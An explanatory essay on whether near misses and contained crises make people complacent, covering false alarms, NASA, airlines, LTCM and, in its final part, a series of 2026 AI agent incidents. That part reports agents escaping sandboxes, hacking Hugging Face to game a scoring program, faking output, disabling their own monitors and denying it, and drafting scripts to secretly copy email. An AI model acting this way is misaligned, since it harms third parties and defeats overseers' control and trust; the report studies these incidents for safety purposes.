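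The people interviewed had little idea how often warnings were false. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although more than half of warnings were false in most of the areas. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what residents believed it to be after the team allowed for other factors, and their beliefs did not predict what they did. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have made them complacent, although the effect may work without their awareness, as felt risk is supposed to.

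A simpler possibility is that some other difference between the counties produced the pattern. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm ratio, so the study compared only 17 places. Two of the 17 events were false alarms. Since the ratio included the year of the event, a warning with no tornado could raise a county's ratio and also give its residents less reason to shelter that day. Only 11% of sampled households took part. Trainor and colleagues asked readers to interpret the result with significant caution.

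A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, analyzed four 2016 online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People were more likely to act if they thought false alarms were common, and also if they thought warnings were accurate. Those two beliefs are hard to reconcile, so people who pay more attention to the weather may simply give higher ratings to both.

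The study found no effect, but it might have missed one that appears at lower false-alarm ratios, because it mostly compared high ratios with very high ones. The average ratio in the surveys was about 87%, and roughly 30% of the participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

Other studies also disagree. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change how often people followed winter weather warnings. They also cite a survey in which false alarms reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and later that year they had to decide again as Hurricane Fran approached. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no cry-wolf effect, because the unnecessary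 evacuation played only a minor role in the second decision.

Even a real decline in response would not always be complacency. If a county's false-alarm ratio rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that a tornado follows a warning would fall by 80%, from one in two to one in ten. If the estimate by Trainor and colleagues held over that whole range, the odds of people taking any action would fall by about 55%, which is less than the decline in the warnings' reliability might justify.

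Together, these studies give little reason to think that repeated false alarms make most people ignore warnings. The casualty figures are hard to dismiss, but the evidence on how people behave is inconsistent.

### Can the results apply to leaders?

The evidence that a single near miss can reassure people is stronger than the evidence on false alarms, because several experiments found similar results in scenarios about spacecraft, houses, cruises and oil rigs. The variety of settings makes a fluke less likely, but Dillon and Tinsley took part in most of this work, so the same researchers chose the scenarios and the measures. Most of the experiments are also more than ten years old. A close replication by an independent team would add more than another scenario from the original group. The airline records that the group later analyzed do at least involve real accidents.

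Hypothetical choices may also exaggerate the effect. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared survey respondents who imagined a hurricane with people who had been through one, and found stronger reactions among those who imagined it. An effect on hypothetical evacuation decisions could therefore be smaller when people have to leave their homes. The payoffs in the rover experiment reduce this problem a little, but no experiment can ethically expose participants to losses comparable to those of a nuclear war.

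Tinsley and colleagues also deliberately excluded last-minute heroic efforts from their experiments and studied only good outcomes that depended on chance. But many contained crises end at least partly because somebody acts well, as Arkhipov did on B-59, Petrov did in 1983, and Grey believed he had done in London. Leaders might gain more confidence from a rescue they can credit to their own skill than from a storm that changed course. The experiments didn't test this, but if it's true, they understate how much confidence people like Grey gain from a near miss.

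The experiments also don't show what happens over the long run. Participants mostly learned about a near miss and made a decision soon afterward, so we don't know whether the effect grows with each near miss or wears off within a week. Trainor and colleagues raised similar questions about false alarms, asking how long the influence of one lasts and how a real tornado between two false alarms affects people's judgment. The answers bear on whether complacency builds from one crisis to the next.

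Leaders also make decisions with other people. Dillon calls research on groups the next logical step, and asks which interpretation would prevail if some members of a group had seen a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. The historical cases suggest that the position of the people who hold a view matters as much as their number. Kokovtsov persuaded the Tsar not to mobilize in 1912, while Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch. Tinsley accepts that bad leadership sometimes stops organizations from learning, but thinks more basic psychological factors also contribute. Experiments on individuals can isolate those factors but can't show how much they matter inside a government.

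In three later experiments, MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically when subtle cues made accountability, the importance of a project or the need to avoid risk more prominent. These results give some support to the idea that people with grave responsibilities would be more careful than students at a computer. A president in a nuclear crisis should need no such reminder. But the Shuttle's managers were responsible for astronauts' lives, and they still took safe returns as a reason to launch again.

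## What long records show in airlines, rocketry and banking

The experiments on near misses ended within minutes, so they can't show whether an organization becomes safer or more dangerous over the following years. Airlines and rocketry have decades of records, so researchers can look at what followed each incident. Banking has long records too, but they mostly cover crises and market prices, and the best evidence on a contained banking crisis is a single case.

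### Airlines

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) uses data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether US airlines had fewer accidents after earlier accidents and near misses. The study counts near misses broadly. Georgetown University, where two of the researchers work, quotes the international definition, which covers any occurrence other than an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation." That includes many events in which luck played little part.

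Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. After near misses, they improved only if there were obvious signs of a major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). For example, they paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before, but didn't look closely at a plane that rolled on the runway when it should have been stopped, because that had not yet caused one (Claims Journal, *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses*, 2016).

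This supports the safety engineers' view that people learn caution from near misses, but only for hazards they already fear. Airlines did not learn from the near misses that might have revealed a new hazard before it killed anyone. Madsen recommends that airlines look at events the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen often, advice that could also have helped NASA's managers with foam.

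The study is weaker evidence of complacency than it may seem. Airlines did not improve after harmless-looking near misses, but that doesn't show they became more careless. They may have been right to ignore some of them. If a rolling plane hardly ever leads to an accident, an airline that fixed the problem would have about as many accidents as one that didn't.

Chance could explain part of the improvement after accidents. An airline that has an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, even if nobody there learns anything. The difference between the two kinds of near miss is somewhat harder to attribute to chance, although alarming near misses may also be more common in bad years.

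### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, studied organizations around the world that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They compared how earlier failures and successes affected the chance that the next launch would succeed. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much an organization learned also depended on its previous experience and the size of the failure.

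Failed launches are hard to conceal, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). They also lead to far more investigation than near misses do. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that within months of the Columbia accident, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. By contrast, after the foam strike of October 2002, NASA asked for a single report and then postponed the deadline.

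The study bears on complacency only indirectly, because a successful launch differs from a near miss. If managers count near misses as successes, as Dillon and Tinsley found, they will presumably learn little from them and soon forget what they do learn. Forgetting may also depend on how much time passes between launches, since staff leave and skills decline. Desai and Madsen (2022) returned to the launch industry in *Take Your Time* to study how timing affects learning.

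The statistics have a more serious problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* argues that the usual method in this field can find learning where there is none, and lists the launch study among those that use it. Suppose every rocket launch has a one-in-ten chance of failure, and nobody learns anything. The method estimates how the chance of failure changes with the number of past successes, holding the number of past failures constant. But the number of past failures stays constant only until the next failure, so each stretch of launches is a series of successes that ends in one failure, and the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest.

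The calculation will then tend to show that successes make failure more likely and failures make it less likely. Anyone who believes that success breeds complacency would take this as confirmation, even though the data are random. When the researchers ran the method on 1,000 sets of random outcomes, most of the results looked statistically significant.

The same method applied to real liver transplants seemed to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produced from random data. In a simpler test on about 112,000 US transplants, when a patient died within a day of surgery, the hospital's next patient was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die that quickly, compared with an average risk of about 1%. The estimate is imprecise, and the hospital might have been going through a bad period, but the test showed no sign of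 learning.

This doesn't refute Madsen and Desai's result, because the controls in such studies may reduce the problem, but it does mean the result needs confirmation by a sounder method. Rocket makers may plausibly learn more from a spectacular failure than from a success, but this study is weaker support for that idea than you would expect from such a long record.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

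Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. Nobel prize-winning economists and famous traders devised its strategy, and the fund bought risky debt mostly with borrowed money. When Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August 1998, investors everywhere rushed into safe assets, and LTCM lost most of its capital in about a month.

The fund had also signed derivatives contracts, whose value depends on the price of something else, covering more than a trillion dollars of assets. Many of the largest banks were on the other side of these contracts, and none could see how much the fund owed the others. The Federal Reserve feared that if everyone tried to sell at once, some markets might "cease to function" for a day or longer, according to *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

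In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in more than a dozen large banks with money at stake. The Congressional Research Service reports that the banks put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund in return. No government money was involved. The banks then wound down the fund's positions in an orderly way, and the wider economy avoided a slump.

The crisis was contained, but how close it came to catastrophe is disputed. Dowd argues in *Too Big to Fail* that the fund would have survived even without intervention and that the Federal Reserve exaggerated the danger to markets. If he is right, regulators had less to learn from the crisis about the fragility of banks than about their own readiness to step in.

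People close to the crisis interpreted it differently. Stanley O'Neal, then Merrill Lynch's chief financial officer, told the commission that the experience was "indelible." He had concluded that a longer panic would have irreparably harmed many firms, including his own. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, found the crisis more reassuring. He had compared banks and securities markets to a car and its spare tire because companies could borrow from one if the other failed, and he said the crisis had confirmed this view.

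In April 1999, Greenspan and three other senior officials signed *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, a report in which the President's Working Group on Financial Markets called excessive borrowing the main policy issue. The group also warned that firms' risk models had underestimated the chance of severe losses, but it cautioned that trying to make defaults extremely rare could do more harm than good.

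Little reform followed. In November 1999 Congress removed most of the remaining barriers between banks and securities firms, and it later deregulated the kind of derivatives that had made LTCM dangerous. The Securities and Exchange Commission took five years to require most hedge fund advisers to register, and a court then struck the rule down. In 1999 GAO recommended that regulators work together to watch for risks that crossed their boundaries, but Congress created a council to do so only after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

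CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Retrospective on the Demise of Long-Term Capital Management* (2018) argues that the problems of 1998 all reappeared in the 2008 financial crisis because neither markets nor regulators had learned from them. That seems a fair description of policy, but complacency may not be the reason. Many officials already believed in deregulation, and banks had lobbied for it for years before the fund's rescue.

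O'Neal's case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on people seeing a contained incident as a sign of vulnerability. He later ran Merrill Lynch, which suffered dramatic losses in 2007. Either he remembered the lesson more clearly after the crisis than before it, or remembering it wasn't enough to protect the firm.

### Expected rescue

A contained crisis can make people take more risk even if they judge the danger correctly. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of losing $100 million, so its expected loss is $10 million. If its managers think the government would cover the loss in four cases out of five, the bank's expected loss falls to $2 million. The managers still put the chance of a loss at 10%, but they have much less reason to spend money on reducing it, which economists call moral hazard.

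The rescue of LTCM in 1998 was one of several. The Federal Reserve had already helped the markets for short-term company debt and silver futures, and it had supported the stock market after the crash of 1987. Regulators had also saved large banks, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-to-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010) traces the government's "too big to fail" rationale to the rescue of Continental Illinois in 1984. With LTCM, officials extended that rationale to a hedge fund, which held no insured deposits.

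By the end of the dot-com boom, traders were using the term "Greenspan put" for their belief that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates and supply money whenever markets were in serious trouble. The Economist described the idea as the talk of Wall Street shortly before the rate cuts of January 2001, so the belief was on record before the later crash it was used to explain.

In September 2008 the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. Harvey Miller, its bankruptcy lawyer, told the commission that hedge funds had expected the Federal Reserve to save Lehman because of the LTCM rescue: "That's what history had proved to them." Miller was describing other people's beliefs after the event. But according to Gulf News' *We forget that the financial crisis had a trial run*, Roger Lowenstein, who wrote a history of LTCM, also thought the rescue had taught people that the government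 would always be there.

There is also good evidence that people misjudged the danger. Lawrence Lindsey, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, told the commission that "we had convinced ourselves that we were in a less risky world," and that a rational investor in such a world would take more risk. His colleagues had reason to feel safe, because the banks had come through the dot-com crash and the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron in good condition. In 2002 Greenspan said that derivatives seemed to have spread the losses effectively, though he conceded that the market was still too new for a thorough test.

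The two beliefs need different remedies. Regulators could correct a misjudged danger by explaining how close the last crisis came to disaster. But the same explanation might strengthen the expectation of rescue by making the government's intervention look more impressive. To weaken that expectation, a government has to make rescue less likely or more expensive for the people it saves. LTCM's original owners did lose most of their stake, but the creditors who had lent it so much came out well.

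The Federal Reserve may have become overconfident in its own remedy, much as Grey did in his conference. When house prices were rising, Greenspan defended a policy of leaving possible bubbles alone and dealing with the fallout afterward. He thought that bursting a bubble on purpose would badly damage the economy, and the policy had worked after the stock market fell. But banks had grown larger and more alike since 1998, and many had borrowed more. Securities firms and banks now got into trouble together, so they could no longer serve as backups for each other.

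Pay is another explanation, and it doesn't require a contained crisis. Traders and executives earned large bonuses in good years and rarely had to return them after bad ones. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, said a bank that held back would lose its people to competitors. An executive in that position might take a risk he fully understood, even if he didn't expect anyone to rescue the bank.

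### Calm markets and later crises

The LTCM rescue gets much of its attention because a larger crisis followed, so it has the selection problem that long records are supposed to avoid. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) avoid this problem by comparing years that led to banking crises with years that did not. Their data cover 60 countries and go back as far as 1800. For each country and year, they compared volatility, or how much monthly stock returns varied, with the country's earlier trend.

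Several years of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, while high volatility did not reliably do so. If volatility stayed one percentage point further below its trend for five years, the probability of a crisis starting the next year rose by about one percentage point. That is a large effect, because a typical rich country has a banking crisis only once every 37 years, or in about 2.7% of years. The effect was smaller over one-year and ten-year periods, perhaps because people need a few calm years to change their behavior and eventually come to regard calm as normal.

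The researchers also found that calm periods led to more lending across the economy and more borrowing by financial firms. Some of this could happen without anyone feeling safer. Many banks set position limits with formulas that use recent volatility, so the limits rise automatically when markets are quiet.

The result holds for the decades after 1945 and for 1985 to 2006 alone, but not for the period before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. It also does not hold among 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crises in that sample. Their explanation is plausible, because the result does hold for the same countries from 1800 to 2010.

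Most importantly, the study shows that people take more risk after quiet years, but it does not test what they do after a contained crisis, which can be a time of high volatility. LTCM nearly failed during a market panic, and the 1987 crash produced some of the highest volatility in American history. A successful rescue might lead to a calm period that encourages more borrowing, but to test this, researchers would need to separate calm periods that followed rescues from those that did not.

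A more relevant result in the study is that countries that had suffered a banking crisis in the past five years were less likely to have another. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people may become more cautious after a crisis. The weakest banks may also have already failed, which would lower the risk even if the survivors had learned nothing.

### How much did near-miss reports help aviation?

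Aviation became much safer over the same decades, and people often credit its near-miss reports. The industry has advantages that banking lacks. Pilots have thousands of incidents to report, while a banker may see one major crisis in a career. In the United States, the agency that investigates accidents is separate from the one that regulates airlines. SMS Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers*, a software vendor's guide, says that people who report to NASA's confidential system receive immunity, which encourages them to disclose incidents they might otherwise hide.

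An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes how much work follows a report. Investigators have to recognize which brief departures from normal practice matter and turn them into changes that make flying safer. Staff shortages can limit this work. Houston, McClure and Crowe's article about NASA's reporting system describes a growing number of reports arriving at an office with limited staff. One came from the crew of an airliner that passed within about 100 feet of a Navy jet on its way into San Diego.

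It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from these reports, because every US airline could use the same system and there is no similar group without it to compare them with. Over the same period, engines also became more reliable, and airlines installed alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground or another plane. The airline study suggests that airlines learned more from accidents than from near misses, and that reports of unfamiliar hazards often changed little. But it may understate the value of reporting, because a comparison between airlines could miss safety improvements they share, such as when a report leads the regulator to order a repair on every plane of one type.

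Reports and surveillance have probably contributed to airline safety, but they don't guarantee that anyone will act. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Investigators then searched existing data for the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data the whole time but had let helicopters keep using the route.

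## The AI incidents of 2026 and what stopped each of them

In the summer of 2026, AI companies were in much the same position as the Federal Aviation Administration before the Washington collision. They kept huge logs of what their systems did, and when they reviewed them, they found incidents that nobody had noticed at the time.

The systems were AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out tasks over many steps and can run code or use websites. Companies often train and test agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to control what the agents can reach. In most of the incidents, agents got out of a sandbox or entered someone else's system without permission, usually to complete a task people had given them.

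### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident took place from July 11 to July 13, when agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the evidence comes from a report by OpenAI and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both dated August 26. The second report is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

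OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it ran the test without the safeguards used in its public products. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

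Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating, so they attacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents began leaving one another messages in the package store, and by the end of the month some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a run of the same hacking test, in which agents were using the store to communicate and move around the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator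 control of it. Staff fixed the flaw and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff repaired the particular fault and left the larger problem in place, as NORAD's engineers had done after the false alarms. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They were uninformed rather than complacent, as senior NASA officials were before Challenger. The advice of June 27 is more likely to have reflected complacency, because the staff who gave it had traced the activity to its source. We can't be sure without knowing whether earlier harmless incidents had reassured them or whether they simply misjudged what they saw.

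Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. That is fair, but investigators found them by looking back after the breach, and we don't know how many similar alerts at OpenAI weren't followed by one.

The earlier incidents probably also made the attack more likely. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* summarizes OpenAI's finding that it had inadvertently trained the model to cheat and to communicate. The constant-chance explanation fits AI agents badly because an incident that people contain, or fail to notice, can still change how later agents behave, whereas a piece of foam that fell off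 a Shuttle had no effect on the next piece.

### How the attack ended

Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every attack coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The remaining agents had learned little about the scoring and stopped focusing on Hugging Face. On July 13, Hugging Face cut off their access.

OpenAI played no deliberate part in this, because it did not know about the attack. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had hacked it. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that a Hugging Face founder later said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm because agents were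 breaking into the company's own network. Staff investigating the alarm found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and on July 20 they realized what had probably happened.

On July 19, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package store. OpenAI stopped the tests and began removing the agents' access, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

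The agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected. The damage could easily have spread further. The agents proposed a change to some of Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached a released product. They also planted a doctored copy of a trusted program where OpenAI's test machines could have run it automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

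This was therefore both a successful break-in and a near miss. Hugging Face's defenders helped end it, but so did an unexplained mass shutdown and the agents' narrow focus on a test score.

### Incidents that came to light later

On June 18, weeks before the attack, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and private files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, in a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on September 10.

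Australian authorities said that the agent had not seen anyone's personal data, and the portal does not handle medical records. Luck was only part of the reason, since an agent looking for spending figures would naturally end up at a statistics portal. But no safeguard at OpenAI limited the harm, and an agent looking for something else might have gone somewhere more sensitive.

The Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to review its own tests. It found three cases in which its model Claude had reached the internet from a misconfigured hacking test and gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. The Anthropic and Meta incidents were smaller than OpenAI's,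 but they make it hard to blame the problem on one company's carelessness.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but that is not the same as agreeing to publication. The company also said that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Accounts differ on whether these episodes count as incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach, while Asianet Newsable, citing Reuters, describes attempts to hack the sites.

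### Incidents from September to November

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions on its network access and contacted a public chatbot while trying to work out who had written a blog post. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

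OpenAI later found that other agents had reached outside services in the same way and that it had not treated all of those cases seriously enough in its monitoring. It also applied the resilient reading, on a very small scale, to some alerts. According to Mediafax, when an agent failed to get the information it sought, the company mistakenly took this as a sign that the agent had not got out, even though its requests had reached the outside world.

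The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in early October, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened tools for monitoring them during internal coding work, and one of them denied it. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. This makes the quick alert in September less reassuring, since alerts require a working monitor.

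The same month, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events, all involving a company called Trajectory Labs. They happened during an outside evaluation of whether AI systems behave as people intend. Epoch AI was not part of that evaluation. The agents accessed no private data.

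OpenAI disclosed another case on November 18. A few weeks earlier, after a reset of the information it was working from, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to see it, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI was unsure of the cause but guessed that the behavior came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

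The table compares the OpenAI incidents for which it is fairly clear what ended them or kept them from doing harm.

| Incident | Who noticed, and when | What ended it | Known harm | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18: an agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, after 54 days | No action by OpenAI, which did not know | Access to private files, but no personal data | Mediafax |
| June 26 to July 5: agents took control of OpenAI's package store | OpenAI, in part after one day and fully after nine | Staff took the store offline after it crashed | An outage | OpenAI |
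| July 11–13: agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI, after nine | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face cut access | Stolen credentials, code and data | Wijk and colleagues |
| July 19: agents took control of part of OpenAI's network | OpenAI, the same day | Staff stopped the tests and removed access | Stolen internal credentials, and some systems possibly exposed to the internet | OpenAI |
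| September 20: a model in training contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI, within 15 minutes | Engineers stopped the run by hand after the automatic stop failed | None known | Tom's Hardware |
| Disclosed November 18: an agent wrote scripts to copy email | OpenAI, within weeks | The agent never ran the scripts | None | Hindustan Times |

No automatic safeguard ended any of these incidents by itself, but monitoring did raise alerts on June 27, July 5, July 19 and September 20. Staff took eight days to act after the first alert and a few hours after the last. This is some evidence that OpenAI learned from the summer's incidents, although one fast response is not enough to establish a trend.

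The list probably makes safeguards look worse than they are, because escapes that a barrier stops immediately are less likely to be reported publicly. On the other hand, it omits incidents that nobody has found, in which no safeguard raised an effective alarm.

The least reassuring cases are those that ended because of the agents' own goals. The agents at Hugging Face moved on when they found nothing useful about the scoring, and the agent with the email scripts did not use them. OpenAI did not choose those outcomes and can't rely on similar ones next time. Arkhipov, by contrast, at least had a formal say in whether B-59 launched its weapon.

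### What the outside investigators could see

Few of these incidents have been investigated by anyone outside the company involved. The three researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read, or had AI read for them, about 1,300 full records of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning. These records are much better evidence of motive than historians have for most ministers in 1914, because the agents often wrote down that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and why they joined in anyway.

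The investigation was also severely limited. The agreed period was June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. The investigators therefore did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's network. They also did not assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repair. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI dictated these terms. Wijk and colleagues instead describe an agreement, and credit OpenAI with twice inviting them back when they found gaps in the data.

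OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators were allowed to say if it removed anything important, and they said it had not, except in cases noted in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. They also admitted worrying about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

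The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI systems to analyze most of it, using one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These systems were often unreliable. Hjalmar Wijk told reporters that the analysis tended to be "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Even OpenAI's researchers could not question the main model in the attack.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence by faking output in about 7% of the records. These fakes were small tests intended to fool the scoring program. The investigators saw no attempt to deceive people, but they could not rule out having missed more convincing fakes.

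The agreement also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters most for judging a contained incident. We therefore know what happened in July but have little idea how likely it was to escalate. The report is consistent both with the view that the agents would have stopped short of serious harm and with the view that they would have done whatever helped their score.

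### Why the incidents are hard to count

In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." The complaint, quoted by NPR, alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing." NPR adds that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered.

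The figure of 80 comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

Other counts are much higher. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* explains that these come from testing and real use, and that most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The total also includes failed attempts.

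These counts measure different things. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but about 700 agents took part in it. In September OpenAI reported that a model had inserted instructions to ignore its normal constraints into its own working summaries. The company found 27 such summaries and described them as a single case. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. That figure can't be compared directly with the 80 losses of control, because one incident may affect several organizations or none.

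Many incidents also happened in tests that invite misbehavior. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempted escapes, but that total would be weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Similarly, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity at Hugging Face as unsafe.

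That argument is weaker than it sounds. A company has to switch safeguards off to learn what its models can do, so the least restricted models will often run on its own network, where some of the worst damage occurred. Several of the incidents also happened outside hacking tests. The agent at the Medicare portal was looking up public spending, and the agents that interfered with their monitors in October were doing ordinary programming.

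Incidents with a common cause are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Anthropic's three cases all came from misconfigured tests, so we learn more from them about how companies set up tests, and less about how often agents escape a properly built sandbox, than we would from three unrelated failures. OpenAI's incidents in May, June and July involved the same package store, and some of the later agents relied on what earlier ones had learned or left behind. Other cases that look related may not be. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and a company called Irregular were separate from the attack.

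Finally, companies choose most of what the public hears about these incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 16, set out a voluntary system for disclosing incidents, along with six reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company warned against using the six to judge how often its models misbehave. Simple cases become public within 6 or 12 business days, but cases involving other organizations can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Incidents that affected outsiders are therefore the most likely to be missing from the public record at any given time. OpenAI also lets the affected organizations decide whether to make their cases public, according to the blogger thezvi in *What Also Happened*.

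A company that looks harder will also appear to have more incidents. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data and expects the work to take months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before this search. A short public list from another company may therefore only mean that it has searched less. As with the voluntary aviation reports that Tamuz studied, the number of known AI incidents could keep rising for a while even if the agents were behaving better.

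## How laboratories, governments and forecasters responded

We can judge whether AI companies became more careful in 2026 by their decisions, but not by the number of known incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, executives called for slower development, companies interrupted training, and officials began drafting rules. Public statements take little effort. Precautions cost money, but companies can drop them once they stop worrying, while laws would still bind them. By early December there had been many statements and several expensive precautions, but hardly any new binding rules.

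### What the companies stopped

When OpenAI realized in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models on research machines where the models could execute code or use the internet. OpenAI reports that it restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what could resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well as it practices tasks by trial and error, so the model can learn to cheat.

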